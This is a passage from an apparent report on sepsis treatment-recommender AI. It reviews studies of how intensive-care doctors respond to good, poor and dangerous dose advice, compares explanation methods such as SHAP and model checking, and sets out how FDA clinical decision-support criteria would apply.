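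Sivaraman and colleagues call choosing a plan near the recommended one "advice adaptation". When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of decisions were adjacent to it, compared with 25.5% among unaided physicians, though this rise was not quite significant on its own. When the recommendation was good, adjacent decisions fell from 48.7% among unaided physicians to 21.3% among those who saw it. The difference between these two shifts was highly significant. In one case, a woman had a kidney infection, low blood pressure and faint crackles in her lungs. Physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose to start a vasopressor only if she did not respond to other treatment. The system could not have recommended this, because none of its 12 treatments is conditional.

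The researchers think that disagreeing with a recommendation made the physicians reconsider the patient. Some of what the physicians reported supports this. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to say it had made them second-guess their plan, and one wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the advice had made them rethink the case.

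A simpler possible explanation is that every physician moves one step towards the system's recommendation, whether it is good or bad. When the advice is good, many physicians are already one step away, so they move to the recommended plan and the number of adjacent decisions falls. When the advice is poor, more physicians start further away, so they end up next to the recommended plan and the number of adjacent decisions rises. The data show this pattern, which could arise even if physicians could not tell good advice from bad.

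In the cases with poor advice, plans adjacent to the system's recommendation were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so the system was often nearly right and moving towards its recommendation was a good idea. If its advice had been badly wrong, the same habit would have moved physicians towards a harmful plan. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so another experiment needs to test the finding.

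The team had seen physicians accept part of a recommendation before. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, April 2023) describes a study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians talked through four cases over video calls. They decided the first case alone and the other three with advice from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had retrained on newer Boston records. They could start or increase each treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers picked moments when the system disagreed with what doctors usually do.

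Clinicians chose the same treatment as the system in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they didn't. Their comments showed how they used it:

- Seven ignored it. They had usually made up their minds already, and in three of their 21 decisions they never mentioned the advice.
- Twelve negotiated. They might accept the fluid and refuse the vasopressor, or agree with the plan but postpone part of it for a couple of hours.
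- Three either took the whole recommendation or none of it, depending on how unsure they felt.
- Two accepted at least part of the recommendation every time.

Habli and colleagues pose a philosophical dilemma in which a doctor either forms her own opinion or accepts the advice blindly. This leaves out clinicians who negotiate with the advice, the largest group in the 2023 study. The study could not show whether negotiating produced better decisions, because its cases had no agreed right answers. In 36 decisions, clinicians who saw the advice departed from what most senior physicians in the study had chosen without it. Only six of those decisions fully matched the system's recommendation, and the other 30 were plans that neither the system nor the senior majority had chosen.

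One senior physician began to lose faith in the system when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low. A system trained on mistimed doses could well give such advice, so clinicians can sometimes catch the result of that fault without knowing its cause. But a less experienced physician who wanted to try fluid first went along with a vasopressor recommendation, saying the choice was "a coin toss anyway". Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as a leg raise or an ultrasound scan, and one described using it to settle a disagreement with the system. Doctors on a real ward can get this information, but neither study let participants do so.

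### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, February 2025) tested advice that was much more obviously wrong. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, into a simulated ward at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The group includes developers of the AI Clinician, but the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control which ones were dangerous.

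Each doctor saw six patients. For each patient, the doctor made an assessment, chose hourly doses of fluid and norepinephrine, saw the recommendation, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients. They revealed only after the experiment that no real system had produced the advice.

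The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would therefore have gone ahead. The paper's abstract reports 92%, which also includes cases where doctors did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. Asking would prevent an unsafe dose only if a senior colleague answered before the pump started.

The researchers found little that predicted who would miss a dangerous dose. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of the dangerous doses and more experienced doctors stopped 83%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%), and if those requests count as catching the error, they did about as well as the senior doctors. Neither previous involvement in AI research nor how unusual the doctor's own first dose had been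 made a detectable difference. But doctors missed so few doses that a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

Unsafe advice made doctors more cautious. Requests for help rose from 40% before they saw any recommendation to 57% after an unsafe one. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors and found that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more at the explanations next to them.

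Other people in the room can also weaken the safeguard. In one of each doctor's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision, but two junior doctors who had planned to stop a dangerous dose let it go ahead.

Stopping a recommendation doesn't mean it had no effect. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

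Influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor accepted it fully. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. For example, a doctor who first chooses 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and always moves a fifth of the way towards the advice ends up at 0.11 if the system recommends 0.15, and at 0.18 if it recommends 0.50. She would probably say she had rejected the second recommendation, even though she nearly doubled her dose.

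These doses are invented, but they match the average shifts in vasopressor dose that Festor and colleagues report, which were 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 mL an hour) than after safe advice (80 mL an hour). The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion. Still, a hospital that counted only accepted and rejected recommendations would miss these shifts in dose.

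### What the final say can catch

The experiments suggest that doctors catch most advice that looks dangerous but are much less reliable at catching bad advice that looks reasonable. Doctors in Festor and colleagues' study stopped about five out of six extreme doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may catch fewer subtle mistakes, because the study used a deliberately extreme definition of unsafe. In the 2026 study, physicians adopted the exact recommended plan more often whether it was good or poor.

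The doctor treating the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia can therefore take little reassurance from the simulation's success rate, because the advice on the screen is within the range of normal practice. Any error in it would be the kind that the physicians in the 2026 study found hard to detect.

Both studies also judged the advice by specialist opinion. This is the best standard available, but a recommender is supposed to improve on current practice. If it recommended a better dose that most specialists considered too low, a panel would rate the advice as poor, and a doctor who rejected it would be counted as having corrected an error. The experiments therefore measure how well doctors stop departures from accepted practice, some of which might be improvements.

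Bad advice was also unusually common in the simulation, where a third of the recommendations were dangerous. If only 10 in 1,000 were dangerous, the doctor with ten patients, who gets 60 recommendations a day, would take about 17 days to see 1,000 recommendations. If she behaved like the doctors in the simulation, she would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous doses and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3 in 100 of her interventions would prevent a dangerous dose. Overruling safe advice does no harm if her own plan is just as good, but it takes time, and she would have little reason to stay alert for the few dangerous recommendations.

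### Workload, fatigue and long use

The doctors in the simulated ward had no time pressure, and the researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient. At that pace, a day's 60 recommendations would take about seven hours. The physicians in the 2026 experiment had no alarms or relatives to interrupt them and took a median of 106 seconds per case, a pace at which 60 recommendations would take about an hour and three-quarters. No doctor in the three studies was tested at the end of a night shift or asked to make more than six decisions.

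There is little evidence on how these conditions would change the results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists time pressure among the factors that can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice or check it too lightly. It found that few studies mentioned that clinicians might lose skills or become slower to spot a system's errors, and none had followed clinicians forward in time to evaluate this systematically.

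Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. Sepsis doses are harder to check than most diagnoses, so clinicians may be more likely to defer to bad dose recommendations. However, the review is about medical education and does not test a treatment recommender.

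The better evidence on workload comes from software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* includes 13 studies of such software. In a 2025 randomised trial of 238 physicians, two of these tools reduced physicians' reported workload. But these tools take over a task that doctors already have, whereas a treatment recommender gives them an extra one.

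People can also stop reading messages when too many are unhelpful. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a nurse who dismisses the night's third sepsis warning by reflex after weeks of false alarms. The example is illustrative and concerns a detection tool, but a doctor who has overruled hundreds of harmless recommendations might start to ignore a treatment recommender in the same way. Months of sensible advice might instead lead her to accept whatever it recommends. Nobody has followed doctors using a sepsis recommender for long enough to know which is more likely.

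Long use could also weaken the skill doctors need to check the advice. *Ontological deskilling* gives the usual explanation, that clinicians practise less, hand some of the thinking to the software, and shift from doing a task to supervising it. Trainees may lose the repetition that would have taught them the task. The doctors in the simulated ward had to commit to their own doses before they saw the recommendation. On a real ward, doctors might see the recommendation first, and some physicians in the 2026 experiment reported that the advice had given them their initial plan.

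The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

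The study was not randomised, and differences in patients or season may account for some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from choosing a dose. But if the same thing happened with sepsis treatment, doctors would become worse at dosing without the system and at judging its advice. The hospital might not find out, because no test shows whether a patient should have received another half litre of fluid, whereas the Polish centres could count adenomas confirmed by a laboratory.

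## Can explanations restore understanding?

The doctor treating the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia sees two doses on the screen and no reason for either. The obvious remedy is to add a reason, and several methods can produce one. A useful explanation would have to show why the system chose this dose for this patient and help the doctor notice if the dose is wrong, all in the few minutes the doctor has.

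Developers can easily neglect whether an explanation helps doctors notice the system's errors, because an explanation that makes doctors follow every recommendation looks like a success. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), which reports a pilot study with 10 clinical stakeholders, defines explainability by whether it helps clinicians calibrate their trust. A doctor with well-calibrated trust relies on the system more when it is more likely to be right.

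*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a study of a sepsis detection tool, questions whether clinicians can use explanations in this way. It notes that advocates of explainable AI assume clinicians have enough technical and quantitative expertise to question and debug a model. Intensive-care doctors know a lot about lactate but usually little about neural networks, so they need explanations they can check against the patient.

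### Dividing a dose among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. A well-known version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given patient and its average output.

In an invented example, a neural network uses mean arterial pressure and lactate to recommend a norepinephrine dose. Its average recommendation is 0.10 µg/kg/min, but it recommends 0.22 µg/kg/min for a patient with low pressure and high lactate. SHAP estimates what the network would recommend given only some of the inputs.

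| Inputs the network knows | Recommended dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Blood pressure only | 0.16 |
| Lactate only | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.22 |

If the network learns the blood pressure first, the pressure adds 0.06 to the dose and the lactate then adds another 0.06. If it learns the lactate first, the lactate adds 0.02 and the pressure adds 0.10. SHAP averages the two orders:

Blood pressure = (0.06 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.08

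Lactate = (0.06 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.04

The shares add up to 0.12, which is exactly the difference between 0.22 and 0.10. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share for input i, n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the network's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum covers every set that leaves out i. The factorials weight each set by the fraction of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

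48 inputs can form more than 280 trillion sets, so the software estimates the shares for a complex model. Most networks also can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients. This can create impossible patients, such as one whose mean blood pressure is 52 while her diastolic pressure, the lowest point between heartbeats, is 80. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) notes that SHAP can be manipulated and recommends excluding cases unlike the training data from the calculation. It also acknowledges that different explanation methods can disagree about the same model.

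A doctor can read a short list of shares in seconds. In the example, she would see that blood pressure raised the recommended dose twice as much as lactate did. She might catch an input error if the list gave a large share to a lactate result she knew was wrong. But the shares only describe how the network responds to its inputs, so they can't show whether 0.22 is a good dose for her patient.

### Similar patients and readable rules

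Another kind of explanation shows the doctor past patients similar to the one she is treating. The system Sivaraman and colleagues tested in 2026 bases its recommendation on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, so those patients are the actual reason for the advice. With a neural network, the software has to estimate afterwards which training examples most influenced the recommendation.

Counts of outcomes can show a doctor when a recommendation rests on little evidence, such as only ten patients. Reading those patients' case histories would take her far longer and still might not explain why their doctors had chosen an unusual treatment.

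Developers can also build a policy that people can read directly, without a separate explanation. For example, a hypothetical rule might be to raise norepinephrine when mean arterial pressure is below 60 and the patient has already had two litres of fluid. This rule would apply to the 71-year-old, whose pressure is 57. Her doctor could see at once that it doesn't use the result of the leg raise, and could overrule it for that reason.

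Cinà and colleagues argue that simple models are not always less accurate, contrary to the usual objection. They cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. Developers could check that model against which patients had strokes, but nobody can check recommended sepsis doses so directly. We therefore don't know how much benefit a hospital would lose by using a simple rule.

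Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that favouring interpretable systems over more accurate ones would be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that patients benefit only through what clinicians do with a system's output, so a less accurate system that clinicians can interpret may sometimes lead to better results. This seems particularly relevant to treatment recommenders, since clinicians often adjust the advice instead of accepting it as given.

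A readable rule comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but only if it is short. The AI Clinician's table can also be inspected, but it is far too long to read at the bedside. Even a short rule can be wrong if developers derived it from misleading records.

### Calculating what a whole policy will do

An explanation of one dose can't show a developer how a policy behaves across all patients. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examined a whole policy with model checking, a technique that calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. The COOL-MC software applies this technique to learned policies.

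A simplified example in the paper shows the idea. A patient in state 0 receives a treatment that leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to state 1 with probability 0.7. The treatment in state 1 leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2. The overall probability of survival is:

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.86

COOL-MC does the same for a full policy by following every state change the policy could lead to. It doesn't sample, so its results have no margin of error, provided the probabilities in the model are correct.

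The February 2026 preprint used ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from about 17,000 of the Boston records using the AI Clinician's method of preparing data. The benchmark has 716 clinical states and the same 25 dose combinations. Gross trained a new neural network rather than checking the AI Clinician's own policy. The network learned to imitate the best policy the model checker could find, and Gross then refined it with reinforcement learning. During refinement, a safeguard replaced any choice that was worse than the best available.

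The best possible policy in this model gives a survival probability of 0.8751, and the worst gives 0.633. The trained network also reached 0.8751, so it was optimal when judged by survival alone.

The explanations revealed a possible weakness in the network, which may have learned to continue or adjust the last fluid dose while giving little weight to how well the patient's organs were working. Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated survival, which fell most without the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross then shuffled each input's values among the states and recorded how often the network changed its choice. By this measure, the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states.

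There are less worrying explanations. Doctors tend to give more fluid to patients they think are very ill, so the previous dose may partly indicate severity. Fluid volumes in millilitres are also larger numbers than most laboratory results, and a network can rely too heavily on large numbers if its developers don't rescale the inputs. But even if the previous dose is a good guide to severity in old records, it would become less reliable once doctors started following the system, because the dose would then reflect the system's earlier advice.

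A doctor who sees one recommendation at a time would be unlikely to notice this reliance, because giving more fluid to a patient who has been getting it often looks sensible. Developers can discover it before a hospital installs the system, when no patient is waiting for a dose. They could also ask more specific questions, such as Gross's example of how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

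The exact figures describe the benchmark and may not hold for real patients. Gross cautions that the results should not guide treatment. The model checker uses the probabilities estimated from the Boston records without testing them, so if doctors' unrecorded reasons distorted those probabilities, it will calculate exact figures for a model that misrepresents patients. It also calculates that no policy can bring the chance of reaching a low-blood-pressure state below 0.5274, but this minimum applies only to the 716 states and 25 treatments in the model. A treatment outside the model might do better.

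### Do explanations change what doctors prescribe?

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test with sepsis doses, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They recruited 86 intensive-care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) with a median of 11 years of clinical experience.

Each doctor worked through 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice. The other 12 came from a pool of 24 real patients in the Boston records. For each case, the doctor saw tables and graphs like those in a British hospital's electronic record and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour.

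Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In the first, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the second, the screen also showed the range of doses that doctors in Boston had given to patients in the same clinical state. In the third, it showed the AI Clinician's recommended doses, and in the fourth, it added an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information shifted the doses.

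| Extra information | Shift in fluid (mL/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The shifts are average distances, in either direction, from the doses doctors chose with no extra information. The AI recommendation had a clear effect, and the explanation added nothing to it. Doctors also took about as long with the explanation (83 seconds per case) as without it (79 seconds), so either they read it very quickly or many ignored it.

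After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Trainees gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not choose doses closer to the explained recommendations, so a hospital that surveyed its doctors about an explanation would learn little about whether it affected their prescribing. Attitudes to AI did not predict how closely doctors followed the recommendations either, and experience made little difference.

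The explanation was weak. The software compared the patient's measurements with the average values for her assigned state and listed the five closest matches. This helps to explain why the system put her in that state, but not why it recommends a particular dose. The list may also hide a poor match. If a patient's heart rate and temperature are typical of the state but her lactate is far from typical, the heart rate and temperature rank highly, and the list may omit the lactate, which would have warned the doctor that the state might not suit the patient.

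An average shift also can't show whether the explanation improved decisions. If it led doctors to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, the two changes could cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Nagendran and colleagues had no agreed correct doses, so they measured influence rather than accuracy. They also used a convenience sample and written cases, and did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons.

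### Bad advice with an explanation beside it

Doctors might still need explanations mainly when advice is dangerous. The eye-tracking study, which took place in the simulated ward where doctors stopped most of the extreme doses, looked at this directly. Next to each recommendation, a large screen showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence comparing the estimated value of the recommended dose with that of the alternatives
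- the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system

The 19 doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but this difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference reliably.

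The doctors did pay attention to the explanations, looking at them three to six times as much as chance would predict from their size on the screen. They rated the explanations 3.2 overall on a scale from 0 to 4, although the past cases scored only 1.4. As in the 2023 experiment, the ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, since doctors did not look longer at the explanations they rated more useful.

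A more basic limitation than the study's size is that, for each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The explanations could therefore reveal a problem with a particular dose only by not fitting it. The study provides no evidence that explanations helped doctors reject dangerous advice, but the researchers did not test an explanation designed to expose the danger.

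A larger experiment on diagnosis did show clinicians evidence of a model's mistake. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

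Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a normal model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Yet the explanations showed the problem by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

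These clinicians had a better chance of catching the error than a doctor choosing a sepsis dose, because the explanation pointed to something irrelevant and the question had a right answer. In an experiment on prescribing antidepressants that Nagendran and colleagues describe, explanations also did not stop clinicians from following deliberately bad recommendations. In another experiment they describe, people outside medicine followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor.

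These experiments all date from 2024 or earlier and mostly used highlighted images, rankings and short notes. Language models can now write a fluent explanation of each recommended dose, as Pei and colleagues' system does. Doctors may find such explanations easier to check against the patient, or may simply find them more persuasive. The older results don't show which, but they are a good reason to test written explanations with wrong doses as well as right ones.

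### True of the model, false of the patient

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead a doctor about her patient. For example, one model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. It would have been accurate to explain that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but some of these patients could have died if a doctor had concluded that they needed less care.

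Sepsis records can mislead in the same way when they leave out doctors' reasons for giving fluid. A system trained on them might recommend less fluid and explain that similar patients did better with less. The explanation would be true of the records and faithful to the model, even though more fluid might have helped every one of those patients. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI, accept this limit and write that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model is causal.

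Some errors are easier to see in an explanation. If developers matched doses to the wrong four-hour period, the system might recommend a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is normal. A faithful explanation would show that normal blood pressure had raised the recommended dose, which most doctors would find suspicious.

Doctors tend to judge an explanation by whether it fits what they know about the body. Several doctors in the 2023 experiment complained that the listed variables were not physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this is a problem for designers, because a system is most valuable when it finds patterns that doctors have missed, and those patterns are likely to look implausible. An implausible explanation could therefore mean that the system is faulty or that it has found something new.

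A plausible explanation can be more dangerous, because it gives the doctor no reason to look further. Suppose the system advised giving the 71-year-old no more fluid and listed her history of heart failure as the reason. Her doctor would probably find this convincing, because clinicians already worry about giving fluid to such patients. But the doctors in the training records had the same worry, and the system may only have learned to reproduce their caution. The doctor still would not know from the explanation whether another half litre would help this patient, whose heart pumped more strongly when the doctor raised her legs.

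### Should hospitals ask for explanations or for proof?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unsuitable for supporting decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help users understand a model in general, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense and relies on intuition instead. Ghassemi and colleagues advise against requiring explainability for clinical use and would rather developers tested their models rigorously, both on their own data and elsewhere.

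Cinà and colleagues answer that this criticism applies mainly to images. If software highlights the kidney area of a scan, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels. A glucose level in a medical record has a clear meaning on its own. A clinician may also learn something if the explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it alarming.

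Explanations help somewhat in sepsis, because a doctor can recognise a wrong lactate result much more easily than a wrong group of pixels. But knowing that the model used lactate doesn't tell her how much norepinephrine a lactate of 6 mmol/L should justify, and specialists disagree about that.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues also warn that post-hoc explanations give people a false impression that they understand a model better, which they call "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working knowledge of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

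The last of those benefits also has a drawback. A doctor who follows bad advice could give the patient's family a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how the system chose the dose, which would make her harder to criticise but wouldn't improve the decision.

Other critics think the demand for explanations is misplaced, because medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a system works for a particular task and care much less about why it works.

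The argument is strong, but it depends on good tests. Testing on another hospital's records, as Ghassemi and colleagues propose, can validate a detection tool but not a recommended dose, because the records don't show how a patient would have done on a different dose. No sepsis recommender has had the randomised trial it needs before the comparison with aspirin holds.

Even a successful trial would leave questions open, because a recommender is less uniform than a drug. If 1,000 patients followed the AI Clinician for three days, they would produce about 18,000 four-hour decisions, or an average of 24 for each of its 750 states. The trial could show that patients did better overall, but it could not test the recommendation for each state. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs, noting that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because the machines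 can fail in ways that users need to control.

Explanations have a clearer role before a system reaches the ward. Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli (2022) take this position in *The role of explainability in assuring safety of machine learning in healthcare*, arguing that explanations can help developers and safety assessors. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients, and to decide which patient characteristics a trial should balance between its groups.

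Explanation methods have worked best when researchers use them to look for faults in a model. Ren and Liao found a model that lowered vasopressor doses as lactate rose, and Gross found one that relied on the previous fluid dose. These researchers could examine many cases and had time to investigate odd results, whereas a doctor at the bedside has one patient and a few minutes. Clinicians still have to judge whether a strange pattern matters, since it may be harmless. A model may also give the wrong dose without showing any strange patterns.

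The doctor would probably gain more from a few facts than from a ranking of the inputs that most influenced the recommendation. The screen could list the measurements the system used, when staff took them, and how many similar patients had received the recommended treatment. She could read this in seconds and would see that nobody had entered the result of the leg raise.

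## What does the law require of clinicians, hospitals and makers?

Two kinds of law apply when a doctor approves a dose recommended by an AI system. Regulation determines whether a company may sell the software and what a hospital must do when using it, while liability law determines who must pay if the advice harms a patient. In the United States, regulation depends partly on whether a doctor can independently check the basis of a recommendation, and the doctor treating the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia mostly can't.

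### When is the software a medical device in the United States?

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without the FDA's permission. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
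2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to see which products the agency intends to regulate.

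The AI Clinician would probably fail the first criterion. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, and one of its examples is software that warns that a patient is getting worse by analysing hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings from her record. The AI Clinician uses vital signs that staff record throughout each four-hour window. A single routine reading generally isn't a pattern, so a company could try to meet the criterion by using only the latest blood pressure and lactate, but the software would then ignore most of what intensive care staff measure.

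A system that fails the first criterion usually fails the second too, because the agency doesn't count a pattern as medical information. The second criterion also covers the studies and guidelines behind a recommendation, and the agency expects independent evidence that these are accurate and reliable. A policy that developers derived from old records and nobody has tested in a trial would have difficulty meeting that standard.

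The third criterion excludes software that gives a specific treatment instruction, so a screen that shows one norepinephrine dose would fail, while a ranked list of options could pass. But under the January guidance, the agency won't enforce its rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. This exception doesn't apply to a sepsis recommender, because the Surviving Sepsis Campaign accepts either more or less fluid after the first few hours.

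A company could meet the third criterion by showing several doses instead of one, but that wouldn't necessarily help patients. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 experiment, physicians who saw two or three options did no better than those who saw a single recommendation.

The fourth criterion is the most relevant to opacity. To meet it, the FDA recommends that companies identify the software's inputs, describe the algorithm and its training data in plain language, report how well the software performed in studies, and tell the doctor when data are missing. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion, even though the decision isn't urgent, because doctors can't see which inputs it used or which ones mattered most.

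The AI Clinician's developers could supply much of that information, but the doctor would still have little time to review it. A patient with a mean arterial pressure of 57 on norepinephrine, for example, needs a decision within minutes. The agency says software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that people are more prone to over-rely on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently.

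FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall on 11 March, shows that this rule has limits. Staff said that an intensive-care setting doesn't by itself make software a device, and that some recommendations about harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion. The guidance also gives an example that sounds close to a sepsis recommender, in which software reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids to keep her hydrated and prevent acid building up in her blood.

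| Criterion | Fluid options from daily blood tests | One dose every four hours in septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No patterns or signals | Passes | Probably fails, because it uses repeated vital signs |
| 2. Medical information | Passes | Probably fails, for the same reason |
| 3. Recommendations, not instructions | Passes, because it gives several options | Fails, because it gives one dose |
| 4. Independent review | Passes if the doctor has enough time and information | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

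The rule about urgent decisions could be challenged, because the statute doesn't mention time. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. The January revision dropped the rule from the third criterion but kept it in the fourth, without defining "time-critical". Even if a court struck the rule down, a recommender like the AI Clinician would still fail the criteria for other reasons.

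If software counts as a medical device, its maker generally needs FDA authorisation to sell it. TREWS, the detection tool, went through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A dose recommender with no such equivalent would need a fuller review.

None of this requires doctors to review the software's recommendations. The fourth criterion is whether the software is intended to allow independent review, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors accept every recommendation without reviewing it.

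### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires hospitals to organise human oversight. It divides duties between the company that makes a system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems.

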